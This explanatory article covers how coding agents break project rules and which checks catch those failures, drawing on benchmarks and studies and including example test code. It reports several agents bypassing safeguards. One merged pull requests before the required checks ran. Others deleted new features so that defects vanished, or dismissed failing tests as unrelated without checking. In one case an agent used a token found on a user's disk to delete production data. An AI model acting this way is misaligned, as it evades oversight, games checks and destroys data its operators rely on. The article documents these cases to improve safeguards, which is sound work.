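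Claude also merged pull requests before any check had run. GitHub takes a few seconds to register the checks that a pull request must pass, and it allows merging until then. Claude opened and merged pull requests within those few seconds, and some of the checks later failed on code that was already part of the project. Meiklejohn describes this as a way around the checks that Claude had discovered, but it might have been an accident of running one command straight after another. It isn't clear from his account which it was. Either way, the merges were unacceptable whether or not the code was sound, because nobody yet knew whether it would pass.

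This single case proves that a large set of end-to-end tests can miss an application's main purpose, and that a rule requiring checks can fail because of a delay of a few seconds. It doesn't show how often either happens, or whether a human programmer working at the same speed would have done better. Meiklejohn blames Claude for the 202 fixes among the project's 833 commits (24%). But fixes made up 252 of 740 commits (34%) on Bilal and Mughal's rental site, so his figure is not unusual for a young application that changes every day.

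## Does telling the agent the rules close the gap?

The shop's revenue page is wrong only because it breaks the shop's own rule that handlers must go through the service layer, whereas a button that sends the wrong field name is broken in any project. An agent that hasn't seen the rule can follow it only by luck, so the obvious remedy is to state it. A developer can put the rule in the request, keep it in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, or run a checker and give the agent the violations it finds.

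### Stating the rule in the task

*SWE-Gate*, a benchmark from September 2026, measures the effect of telling the agent the rules on 303 bug repairs in 75 Python projects. Each task has a functional test for the bug and a separate constraint test for a rule based on a real reviewer's comment.

In one task, a function that exports data tables silently accepts a data type it can't handle. The functional test checks that the repaired function raises an error, and the constraint test checks that the error message names the unsupported type, such as `complex128`. A patch whose message reads only "unsupported data type" passes the first test and fails the second.

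To build the tasks, a language model extracted rules from review comments in well-known projects. For each rule, it looked for a place in another project where the same rule would make sense and planted a bug there. It also wrote one repair that broke the rule and one that obeyed it. The researchers kept a task only if the tests gave these results:

| Version of the code | Functional test | Constraint test |
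|---|---|---|
| Original project | Pass | Not required |
| Project with the planted bug | Fail | Not required |
| Bug repaired, rule broken | Pass | Fail |
| Bug repaired, rule obeyed | Pass | Pass |

The third row shows that a patch can fix the bug and still break the rule, and the fourth shows that a patch can satisfy both tests. People then inspected every remaining task.

Four models attempted each task once with only the bug report and once with the rule as well. The results, in percent, were:

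| Model | Bug fixed, rule withheld | Bug fixed, rule stated | Fixes that broke the rule, withheld | Fixes that broke the rule, stated | Joint success, withheld | Joint success, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 45.4 | 29.5 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0 | 66.7 | 45.8 | 35.6 | 38.0 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6 | 61.7 | 49.3 | 35.8 | 36.3 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8 | 9.2 | 79.2 | 53.6 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

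When the models weren't told the rule, 346 of the 706 patches that passed the functional test (49%) broke it, according to figures calculated from the published rates. When the models were told the rule, 221 of 644 passing patches (34%) still broke it. Stating the rule helped every model, but most of the violations remained.

However, GPT-5.4-mini fixed 30 fewer bugs when it was given the rule, and passed both tests on only ten more tasks. The researchers suggest that an extra requirement may steer an agent away from a simple repair that would have worked. With one attempt per task, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

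Some rules were harder to follow than others. GPT-5.5 obeyed 82% of the rules about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one, but only about 63% of those about extending a fix to similar cases or releasing resources such as open files. A patch that deals only with the reported failure can easily break the last two kinds of rule.

### Why 34% is not an everyday rate

The researchers built every task so that a violation was possible, rejecting any location where every plausible repair would have obeyed the rule anyway. In ordinary work, many changes involve no such rule, or the obvious repair already follows it. If one repair in ten carried this risk and agents broke the rule in 34% of those, the overall violation rate would be 3.4%.

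The benchmark also covers only rules that a test can check by running the code. Many architectural boundaries, including the shop's service-layer rule, are hard to check that way, so the 34% doesn't measure how often agents break them.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (November 2026) reports a much lower violation rate in real open-source projects for one kind of architectural rule, which limits what each part of the code may import. The study collected these rules from the projects' instruction files, then examined 7,480 later commits to code that the rules covered. Only 14 commits (0.2%) added a forbidden import. Five were among the 1,728 commits with visible traces of an agent, and nine were among the other 5,752. Fourteen violations are too few to tell whether agents break such rules more often than people do.

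The two figures are so far apart partly because most commits offer no reason to add a forbidden import. Reviewers may also have stopped some violations before they reached the project.

### Do instruction files help?

Many projects keep an instruction file, also called a context file, so that developers don't have to repeat every rule in every request. The file is usually named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` and typically describes the project's layout, build and test commands, and coding rules. More than 60,000 public projects have one.

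*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written one. Four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted the tasks without a file, with a file generated by a language model, and with the developers' own file. The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the generated files lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. Generated files also raised the cost per task by about 23%.

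The agents did follow the instructions, which led to more testing and exploration and accounted for part of the higher cost. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting hand-written ones to requirements that the project's README doesn't already cover.

A smaller experiment also found no benefit. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave 15 tasks to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17 to Codex with GPT-5.5, across 288 scored runs. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. In Khatri's simulation, an experiment of this size would detect a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

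Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few tests, and concluded that the agents had lacked skill, not information about the project. In one run, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Nothing in the project's instruction file would have corrected that choice.

But both experiments measured success with functional tests. An instruction file could make every handler in the shop use the service layer without changing the score. The results are good evidence that instruction files do little to help an agent fix bugs, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the files help it follow the project's rules.

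A file can also change how an agent works without changing its result. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with it. The difference could be due to chance, since the comparison covers only four tasks, but it fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that agents act on explicit instructions.

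### Rules that the code already breaks

An instruction file can help only if its contents are right. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* compared 3,602 of these files with the code they describe. The instructions were mostly accurate about where things are, with an estimated 2.2% of the named files and folders wrong.

The import rules were less reliable. Of 184 rules that a program could check, 33 (18%) were already broken on the day they were written. In most of those cases, the offending code was older than the instruction file, and nearly all 33 rules stayed broken. One project's file bans a standard Go package for handling JSON, a common data format, from its business code, but that code imported the package 107 times. Another project's file bans a library for building web pages because the team is removing it. That project imported the library 132 times when the rule was written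 and 74 times at the end of the study.

These files seem to describe the architecture a team wants rather than the one it has. An agent then gets a rule and dozens of examples that break it, a contradiction that a new colleague could ask about. The study did not test whether agents follow the rule or the examples. Sun and colleagues found that agents copy security flaws from neighbouring code, so agents may well copy forbidden imports too. A team can reduce the risk by marking such a rule as a goal and listing the current exceptions.

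### Diagrams, prose or code

How a team writes down its architecture may also matter. Canedo's August 2026 experiment compared five ways of presenting the same design for a task manager built from separate services: plain prose, diagrams with a list of rules, a formal description of the web interface, a notation for nested components, and typed interfaces in TypeScript. Six models each built the program three times from each version, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the results out of 10.

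The format made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose averages ranged only from 8.33 to 8.50. Weaker models were more sensitive to it. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented a third of the required web addresses when it worked from prose and all of them when it worked from TypeScript interfaces. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, got its lowest score, 4.50, with the interfaces. Each combination had only three attempts, so many of these differences could be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the diagram version alone ranged from 7.25 to 9.50.

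Giving the model the design mattered far more than how the design was formatted. In three further runs, Canedo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the required features, and its average score was 5.08, down from 8.42 when it had the design in prose. The programs had all the required web addresses, but none had the shared event channel that the design called for. The model could not have known it was wanted, so the low score reflects missing information, not a lack of ability.

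An automated check barely detected the difference, scoring the same programs at 96.8% for compliance with the design, compared with 100% for the programs built from prose. Most of the apparent benefit of the guidance therefore depends on one language model's judgement.

### Turning an instruction file into checks

A rule in a file has no effect if the agent overlooks it. *ContextCov* converts the file into small programs that check the agent's work:

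1. It splits the file into separate instructions and keeps the headings above each one, so that "use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the web pages.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a complete rule and decides whether it concerns commands, code style or architecture.
3. Another model writes a check for it. Rules about commands become wrappers that intercept a command before it runs. Style rules become searches of the code, and most architectural rules become searches of the import graph.
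4. When a check fails, the agent receives the rule and, for code, the location of the violation. It has up to five rounds to correct its patch.

Rules that need judgement, such as not using another component's stored data, go to a language model that can only issue a warning.

VS Code's instruction file, for example, forbids the command `npm run compile`. A wrapper can block that command and show the agent the rule.

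GPT-5.2 attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks under three conditions, always with an instruction file. In the first condition it had nothing else, in the second Claude Opus 4.5 also criticised its patches, and in the third it received the results of the checks.

| Feedback | Patches with no detected violation | Issues resolved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% | 36.7% |
| File and a critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 28.3% |
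| File and executable checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 52.0% |

The critic made compliance worse, apparently because it led the agent to address other complaints. With the executable checks, the remaining violations all concerned code style, and none involved a forbidden command or the architecture.

Part of the rise in compliance comes from the method, because the same checks that guided the agent also produced the final score. A patch that broke a rule in a way the checks missed would count as clean. People also reviewed a sample of the violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code, and found that about one in six was a false alarm. The checks apply a strict interpretation of ambiguous rules, so "use pnpm" blocks every competing package manager throughout the project.

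A language model, not the developers, wrote the instruction files from each project's documentation and settings, because the old versions of the code in SWE-bench had no such files. The improvement in resolved issues is less certain than the improvement in compliance, because its p-value of 0.031 would not be significant after correcting for the study's three comparisons.

### Returning located violations

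*Fixed or Deleted?* (November 2026) studies agents that repair existing violations. The study used 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects, containing 31 planted defects, and five more pull requests with no defect. Some defects were visible in the code itself, such as calls that used a function's old name, but most broke a project's own rules. For example, one pull request made data-handling code import part of the web interface, and another added a command without the test the project requires.

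Three Claude models worked on each pull request five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model worked alone and had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the code for it. The model got a second session if problems remained.

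The agents had no tools for compiling code or running tests. The researcher built the results afterwards and counted a run as repaired only if every defect was gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. The share of the 125 runs that met this standard was:

| Model | Working alone | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
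| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the checker repaired twice as many runs as Claude Fable 5.1 alone, at about a fifth of the cost.

The author works for the company that sells CodeAssure. However, she wrote the defects and their scoring rules before any agent ran, and she published the outcome of every run. The checker also had a large advantage because it was configured with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. It detected all 31 defects, at least in part. Nine free analysis tools without those rules together found eight, and comments from GitHub Copilot's standard code review did not significantly improve the repair rate. In a real project, someone would first have to write the rules down, and the list would probably have gaps.

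The study also had no condition in which the agent received the rules as text but no findings. Four of the ten projects had instruction files that agents could read in both conditions, and some of these files described rules that the defects broke. Where no file described a rule, an agent working alone had to infer it from the code. The study therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning the rule and how much came from learning where the code broke it.

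An incomplete list of findings can make an agent do worse. In one pull request, a function had gained a required argument, which broke four calls to it. The checker reported only one. In four of five runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed that call and stopped, although it had repaired all four calls every time it worked without the checker's findings.

### Deleting the feature to remove the fault

In 44 of its 125 runs alone, Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the defect the wrong way, by removing part or all of the new feature. Usually it deleted a file that the pull request had added. If that file contains a forbidden import, deleting it does remove the import. The model would have scored 80% instead of 45% if the score had measured only whether the defect was gone. A functional test could also miss the deletion if it covered only features that existed before the pull request.

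The checker's findings did not solve this by themselves. CodeAssure also warns the agent when it has deleted a file that the pull request added, and the researcher repeated the experiment with that warning turned off. These are the numbers of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature:

| Model | Working alone | With findings but no deletion warning | With findings and the warning |
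|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Even with the warning on, agents in eight runs kept the Python file but deleted the function inside it that did the new work. This satisfied the layering rule but removed the behaviour the feature was meant to add.

Agents working alone also changed code that had nothing wrong with it. On the five clean pull requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 and removed the feature in the other five. No agent with the checker changed any code, but those agents were told to fix the reported findings, and there were none. The agents working alone were told to look for problems.

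### Ignorance of a rule and failure to follow it

An agent can write the same faulty handler because it never had the rule or because it had the rule and broke it. A developer can often tell which happened by running the task again with the rule stated. If the violation usually disappears, the agent probably lacked the information. A violation that persists shows that the agent failed to follow a rule it had been given.

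*SWE-Gate* allows a rough version of this test. GPT-5.5 broke the rule in 104 of 229 working repairs when it wasn't told the rule and in 67 of 227 when it was. Not knowing the rule would then account for a little over a third of the violations. The estimate is crude because the model tried each task only once in each condition and did not fix exactly the same bugs both times. Other evidence also suggests that telling agents the rules is not enough. In Yu and colleagues' SWE-Shield experiment, agents still broke constraints in more than 30% of patches after receiving them. In SlopCodeBench, agents given a list of bad habits to avoid wrote cleaner code at first, but the list rarely slowed the code's decline.

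An agent can break a rule because it doesn't notice that the rule applies, or because it can't write code that satisfies it. Showing the agent where it broke a rule helps to separate these causes. In the *ContextCov* experiment, the agent had the rules in every condition, but compliance rose from 67.0% to 88.3% when it was also told which ones it had broken. It could therefore correct many of its violations once it knew about them. Similarly, the security-training study found that showing the model a concrete attack helped far more than naming the type of weakness.

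Claude Fable 5.1's results fit this explanation. Without the checker, it repaired the defect in 14 of 15 runs where the defect was visible in the code, but in only 13 of 45 where the defect broke an architectural rule. With the checker, it repaired all 45, though this count doesn't consider whether the code compiled. The model could clearly make most of these repairs, but it often didn't have access to the rules, so its low score without the checker reflects both missing information and failure to notice violations.

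Some violations belong in neither group because the rule is unclear. For example, "Use pnpm" might or might not forbid another package manager in a separate folder. An agent that chooses the wrong reading has not ignored the rule. The developer has to decide what the rule means, because a stricter checker would only enforce someone else's guess.

The distinction also affects how a reviewer should judge the agent. If nobody told it about the service layer and the existing code gave no clear sign of the rule, the revenue page is still unacceptable, but the agent is not at fault for writing it. If the agent runs a command that its instructions forbid, it has acted unacceptably even if the patch is perfect.

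## Which checks would catch these failures before release?

The CodeAssure and *ContextCov* experiments showed that agents can correct many violations once a checker points them out. But each kind of check detects only some kinds of fault. For example, a team could keep rerunning the shop's unit tests without finding out that the cancel button is broken.

### Matching failures to checks

| Failure | Check that can catch it | What the check can still miss |
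|---|---|---|
| A handler imports the database code | Dependency-rule test | A database that another function passes in |
| A customer can cancel a stranger's order | Test with another customer's order | Attacks that nobody thought of |
| A test runs the code but checks little of what it does | Mutation testing | Code that should exist but doesn't |
| The code gives a wrong answer for an untested input | Property-based or differential test | A rule that nobody stated, or a mistake in both versions |
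| The page and the server use different field names | Contract test | A lost login cookie or a missing setting |
| The page, server and database don't work together | End-to-end test of the user flow | Wrong data that no page displays |
| The agent uses data or passwords without permission | Permission limits and assertions on the action log | Misuse of access that the agent is allowed to have |
| The code fits only the tests the agent saw | Scenarios hidden from the agent | Requirements that the scenarios leave out |
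| The code breaks an unwritten rule | Human review | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
| The code fails only under real use | Gradual release with rollback | Silent faults, and harm that nobody can undo |

### Dependency rules

A dependency-rule test fails when one part of a program uses another part that it may not use. For Python, a tool called import-linter reads such rules from a settings file. The shop's rule could look like this:

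```ini
[importlinter]
root_package = shop

[importlinter:contract:handlers]
name = Handlers must not import the database
type = forbidden
source_modules =
    shop.handlers
forbidden_modules =
    shop.database
allow_indirect_imports = True
```

The last line allows a handler to import a service that imports the database, which is how the shop wants its handlers to work.

This rule catches the revenue page, whose handler has to import the database to read from it. It misses the original `cancel_order`, which imports nothing. The caller passes the database in as `db`, and import-linter looks only at imports. ArchUnit, a similar tool for Java, would catch a Java version of this handler that named the database class as a parameter type, because ArchUnit counts parameter types as dependencies. In Python, the team could add a cruder test that searches the handlers for the name `db`:

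```python
def test_handlers_do_not_use_the_database():
    for path in Path("shop/handlers").glob("*.py"):
        tree = ast.parse(path.read_text())
        names = {n.id for n in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(n, ast.Name)}
        assert "db" not in names, path
```

This test catches `cancel_order`, but it would miss the same code if the agent had named the parameter `store`. The team should therefore also write a test that cancels an order and then checks the stock count. The service layer puts cancelled goods back into stock, so this test will fail for any handler that skips that step, however it reaches the database.

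These checks should run automatically on every change. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, developers rarely fix the violations that such tools find, but automatic checks let them catch and fix violations before each release.

### A test with another customer's order

The original test let customer 4 cancel customer 4's own order. This one adds a second customer:

```python
def test_cannot_cancel_another_customers_order():
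    db = InMemoryDatabase()
    db.save(Order(id=18, customer_id=5, payment_id="P91", status="paid"))
    admin_payments = Mock()

    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        cancel_order(4, {"order_id": 18}, db, admin_payments)

    assert db.get_order(18).status == "paid"
    admin_payments.refund.assert_not_called()
```

The original function fails this test because it cancels the order without raising an error. The last line also catches a function that pays the refund first and checks the owner afterwards. The test doesn't catch the missing stock or the broken button. It also accepts a function that checks the owner and then issues the refund through the administrator's interface, which has far more access than the task needs. A reviewer could spot that, or the team could give the website a payment account that can refund only the order in question.

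### Weak assertions and untested inputs

Mutation testing measures how much a test checks. A tool makes a small change to the code, called a mutant, and reruns the tests. If they still pass, they don't check whatever the tool changed.

In the first version of `cancel_order`, a tool could delete the line that pays the refund. The team's original test would still pass, because it asserts only that the order's status is "cancelled". The test might also pass without the line that saves the order, if the temporary database returns the stored order itself instead of a copy.

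Mutation testing can't reveal a missing ownership check, because it only changes code that exists. Rerunning the tests for every mutant is also slow, so a team might mutate only the lines that a patch changed.

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for all inputs, and a tool such as Hypothesis generates hundreds of inputs, looking for one that breaks it. For the shop, one rule could be that cancelling an order leaves every other order unchanged. The function that cancelled every order would fail as soon as the tool generated a second order. Another rule could be that cancelling the same order twice pays only one refund. Somebody still has to write each rule, but one rule covers many cases that nobody would write out by hand.

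A differential test runs two programs on the same inputs and reports any difference. PatchDiff did this with an agent's patch and the human fix. The shop could compare its revenue page with `order_service.revenue` on randomly generated orders. The test would pass at first, then fail when the developer changed how the service treats partial refunds. Differential tests can't detect a mistake that both programs share.

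### The connection between page and server

A contract test checks that two components use the same format for the messages they exchange. The team writes down the format once, for example that a cancellation request has a numeric field named `order_id`. One test checks the page's request against this contract, and another passes the server code a request that follows it. The original page would fail because it sends `orderId`. Neither test needs a browser or a running server, so both are fast. But they don't check whether the browser sends the login cookie or whether the live database has the right columns.

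An end-to-end test covers those as well. With Playwright, a tool that controls a browser, the customer's user flow takes a few lines:

```python
def test_customer_cancels_order(page):
    log_in(page, "kim")
    page.goto("/orders/17")
    page.get_by_role("button", name="Cancel order").click()
    expect(page.get_by_text("Order cancelled")).to_be_visible()
    page.reload()
    expect(page.get_by_text("Order cancelled")).to_be_visible()
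```

Reloading the page matters because a script could show the message even if the server saved nothing. The test catches the wrong field name. It can catch all five faults in the chain behind the click if it runs against the ordinary build with the live site's settings and a copy of its database structure. It misses the unguarded refund because Kim cancels her own order, and the stock error because the order page doesn't show stock.

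### The agent's own access

None of these tests can detect an agent that emptied a shared database while it worked. The most reliable protection is to run the agent on a machine that can reach only a temporary database. The agent then can't touch the shared one, whatever it finds in a colleague's settings file. PocketOS had no such limit, so a token on the user's disk was enough to delete its production data.

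A team can also check the database server's log after each run:

```python
def test_agent_used_only_its_own_database():
    for entry in database_log:
        if entry.client == AGENT_MACHINE:
            assert entry.database == "agent_tmp", entry
```

The log check identifies the agent by its machine instead of its account name, because an agent using a stolen password would appear in the log as someone else. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. This check catches the agent that changed order 17 in the shared database, but only after the damage is done, and it doesn't evaluate the patch. It also misses `git commit --no-verify`, which needs its own rule. The simplest rule is to rerun the project's checks on a server the agent doesn't control.

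Plain assertions like this have an advantage over asking a language model to review the record, since model judges tend to attribute the failure to a different step when they are shown how the run ended. But assertions work only for rules a team can state exactly.

### Tests written by the same agent

An agent that writes both the code and its tests can put the same misunderstanding in both. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, where two things fail together because they share a cause. Having a second agent write the tests doesn't help if that agent picks up the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code.

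*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that models wrote tests that caught about 25% of faults when they saw only the task description, but about 14% when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code. The study covered five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used faulty solutions to short Python exercises and kept only faults that at most half of the reference tests exposed. Asking the model to reason step by step about the code before writing tests did not close the gap.

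The difference did not show up in coverage, because the tests ran more than 95% of the lines on average with either method, for every model. The faults were designed to be hard to find and the models were small, so the two percentages may not apply to leading agents. But the remedy takes little effort, since a team can have the tests written from the requirements, in a new session, before any code exists.

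Larger agents have a similar problem. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 73 features to build in stages. At each stage, the agent extended its own earlier code and could run its own tests, but it never learned the results of the hidden tests. Agents ended 73.8% of the stages with their own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. An agent's passing tests were therefore almost no evidence that its code was right.

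Failing tests didn't help much either. In 367 stages the agent's last test run failed, and in 321 of these the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. It checked that claim in only 23 cases, by running the same test on the starting code. A team should not let an agent dismiss a failing test without this check, which takes a single command.

Tests that a model writes for itself can also reject correct code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on test suites that four models wrote from a specification alone. Depending on the model, the suites failed 13% to 84% of wrong implementations, but a correct human implementation passed only 30% to 56% of the suites. Claude Fable 5's suites caught wrong code least often (13%, based on only seven projects) and accepted correct code most often (56%).

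Asking for more tests isn't enough to catch these failures. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compared agents' tests with developers' tests in 240 projects and found that the agents' advantage on standard measures came largely from writing more tests, not stronger ones. A company can at least filter out useless tests. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a trial at Instagram in which 75% of generated tests could be built, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage.

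A team can't rely on its existing tests alone, because they often don't run the code an agent has changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python projects. In nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines.

### Scenarios hidden from the agent

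A hidden scenario is a test that the agent can't read or run, so the agent can't fit its code to the test. For the cancel-order task, a hidden scenario might cancel an order, check the stock, and then order the same goods again.

Hidden scenarios should cover the whole feature, not just the latest addition. In *FeatureArc*, 273 runs passed the tests for their last stage, but 69 of those (25%) failed when Wang and colleagues tested the complete feature on the final code.

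A hidden test is fair only if the agent could have known what it requires. Some of SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests were unfair because they required a function name that the task didn't mention. *FeatureArc* checked for this problem by examining 60 stages in which the agent's own tests passed but the hidden tests failed. The specifications stated the expected behaviour in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the starting code implied it in the other 14.

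Hidden scenarios also lose their value if a team returns each failure message to the agent until everything passes, because they then become ordinary visible tests. The team should reserve some scenarios to run only once, when the code is otherwise ready.

### How reliable are agents that test web applications?

Writing browser tests by hand takes time, so several groups have tried using agents to explore an application and report its faults. Their results range from 26% to 96%, largely because the groups gave their agents very different amounts of help.

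The lowest figure comes from *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). An AI service built 100 web applications, and people wrote a checklist of 1,750 expected behaviours, 448 of which failed. Each agent received only the description used to build the application, and had to write its own checklist, try each item in a browser, and report what failed.

The score is F1, which combines recall (the share of real faults that the agent found) and precision (the share of its reports that were correct). GPT-5.1 did best, with an F1 of 26.4%. It found a third of the faults, and about a quarter of its reports were correct. Agents often mistook a slow page for a broken one and tended to pass anything that did not look obviously wrong.

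Much of the difficulty was deciding what to test. No model's checklist covered as much as 70% of the human one. The models covered about 80% of the items on basic functions, but only about half of those on unstated constraints, such as a rule that two people can't book the same meeting room for overlapping times. When Kong and colleagues supplied the human checklist, Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 rose from 21.9% to 49.2%, and the model scored 66.7% on the constraints. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones probably do better.

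The highest figure comes from *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a tool of the same name on 100 bugs planted in four established open-source applications. The researchers gave the tool written requirements that described each step and its expected result. It had 96% precision and 96% recall, while an earlier tool had 26% and 69%. It also found 22 of 23 real bugs that the researchers had recreated from public reports.

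WebTestPilot has a model write assertions in code, using values from earlier pages, rather than simply asking it whether a page looks right. For example, after a product is added to a shopping cart, the assertion requires the new subtotal to equal the old one plus the product's price, and the program checks the arithmetic exactly.

The 96% depends on the conditions of the experiment. The requirements were complete. When a separate trial removed a tenth of their sentences, the share of tests the tool could carry out fell from 100% to 70%. Every test also contained a bug. At 96% precision and recall, the tool would raise about four false alarms in 100 tests. If only five of those tests contained a bug, it would find about five bugs and still raise about four false alarms, so only 55% of its reports would be right.

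Some newer results fall between these extremes. For *GUITAR-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted 95 defects in 20 applications, using patterns from real bug fixes. The agents received no description, only the running application and a limit of 300 actions. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 found 69 of the defects (73%). The same model found 42% when a simpler program managed its screenshots and notes, so the surrounding software mattered a great deal.

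Most of the missed defects were on screens that the agents had already visited. In one application, a converter turned 421 into the Roman numeral for 420. An agent tried 421 and noted that the converter worked normally. Even Claude Code found only half of the defects whose effects appeared on a later screen.

Reading the code is not a good substitute for running it. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, tested both on 102 generated applications. Claude Opus 4.7 found 43% of the known bugs when it wrote scripts to control a browser and 36% when it only reviewed the code. The reports differed more in accuracy. On average, 38% of its reports matched a known bug when it used the browser, compared with 11% when it only read the code, because many of the faults it reported from reading never appeared in practice.

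*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) evaluated a testing agent on 20 small applications, ten of which were broken. The agent missed no defects in 40 evaluations and raised five false alarms. But with only ten broken applications, an agent that missed one in five would still have about a 10% chance of catching them all.

### Models that check architecture decisions

A language model is the obvious alternative for checking architectural rules that an import checker can't verify. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, from February 2026, examined 980 decision records from 109 open-source projects. A decision record is a short document in which developers explain an architectural choice.

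For each decision, a small model called Marco-o1 received the text and the five pieces of code that seemed most relevant. It labelled the code as compliant, non-compliant, or not enough to judge compliance. Three other small models then reviewed the label. On 305 decisions that people checked, Marco-o1 was right 91% of the time. It labelled 88% of the violations correctly, but only 69% of the decisions that could not be judged from code alone.

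The 91% is less useful for catching violations than it seems, because the models were told to answer "not compliant" both when the code contradicted the decision and when they found no evidence of the decision. They received only five pieces of code, so a missing piece could look like a violation. In the shop, such a checker might report that handlers bypass the service layer because it had not received the handler that uses that layer.

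At least one model was wrong on 92 of the 305 decisions. Of these, 42% concerned servers and deployment, where the relevant settings are often outside the source code. The three reviewing models saw Marco-o1's answer before giving their own, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that it was right. A team could use such a model to choose code for a person to examine, but should not let it block a release by itself.

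### Why a second check adds less than it seems

No check catches every bad change, so teams combine them. Suppose 100 changes pass the functional tests but 30 of them are bad. One extra check catches 60% of the bad changes, and another catches 50%.

If the checks miss faults independently, 30 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6 bad changes escape both. But if the weaker check catches only faults that the stronger one also catches, 30 × 0.4 = 12 escape. Fewer than six could escape if the team chose the weaker check to catch faults that the stronger one misses.

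Each check also blocks some good changes by mistake. If each blocks 5% of them, independently of the other, the two checks together block about 7 of the 70 good changes (70 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 7). The remaining 63 are released along with either 6 or 12 bad ones, so 9% or 16% of the released changes are bad.

With the same figures, if the weaker check is independent of the other check, adding it stops six more bad changes and delays about three more good ones. It is then worth running if a bad release does more than about half as much harm as delaying a good change (3.3 / 6 ≈ 0.55). If it catches only faults the other check already catches, it delays good changes for no benefit.

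Similar checkers miss some of the same defects. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents on GUITAR-Bench, and all seven missed 18 of the 95 defects. If the agents had missed defects independently, the product of their miss rates implies that all seven would have missed only about five. The six weaker agents together found 53 defects, fewer than Claude Code found alone.

Agents doing the same job can still find different failures. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), agents looked for incorrect programs among 20,375 that official tests had accepted. Codex found 589, and five agents together found 906, over 50% more.

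A team can measure the overlap in its own checks by planting known faults and recording which checks catch each one. Checks are more likely to complement each other if their standards of correctness come from different sources. The shop's import rule comes from its architects, the browser flow from what customers want to do, and the database log from the server. Three language models reading the same patch have much more in common, so each is less likely to catch faults the others miss.

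### Human review and gradual release

A human reviewer can object to something that nobody had thought to write down. But review takes time, and reviewers are inconsistent. Even METR's maintainers turned down some patches that their own projects had merged. People also miss faults when they try out an application. Hong and colleagues' testing agents found many bugs in their 102 applications after human testers had finished. Reviewers' time is therefore best used on questions that testing can't settle, such as whether customer service should be able to refund any order at all.

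Some faults appear only with real customers, so many companies release a change to a small group first. The shop could show the new cancel button to 1% of its customers and switch it off again if errors increased. Such a trial detects common faults much better than rare ones. If one cancellation in 1,000 pays a double refund and the trial includes 200 cancellations, the chance of seeing at least one double refund is 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰).

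The shop also has to compare its stock count with the warehouse, because missing stock produces no error message and the team wouldn't notice it otherwise. Rollback restores the old code but not the old data, so it can't recover money that the shop has refunded to a stranger or rows that nobody has backed up.

### Choosing checks by harm and reversibility

Running every check on every change would be too slow. WebTestPilot takes a median of 29 seconds per step, so 50 ten-step user flows run one after another would take about four hours. A dependency rule or contract test usually takes seconds, so an agent can run it after every edit. Browser flows can wait until the agent reports that it has finished, and mutation testing can run overnight. Whatever the schedule, the project must block merging until the required checks have finished, or an agent may merge before they do, as Claude did on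 Meiklejohn's app.

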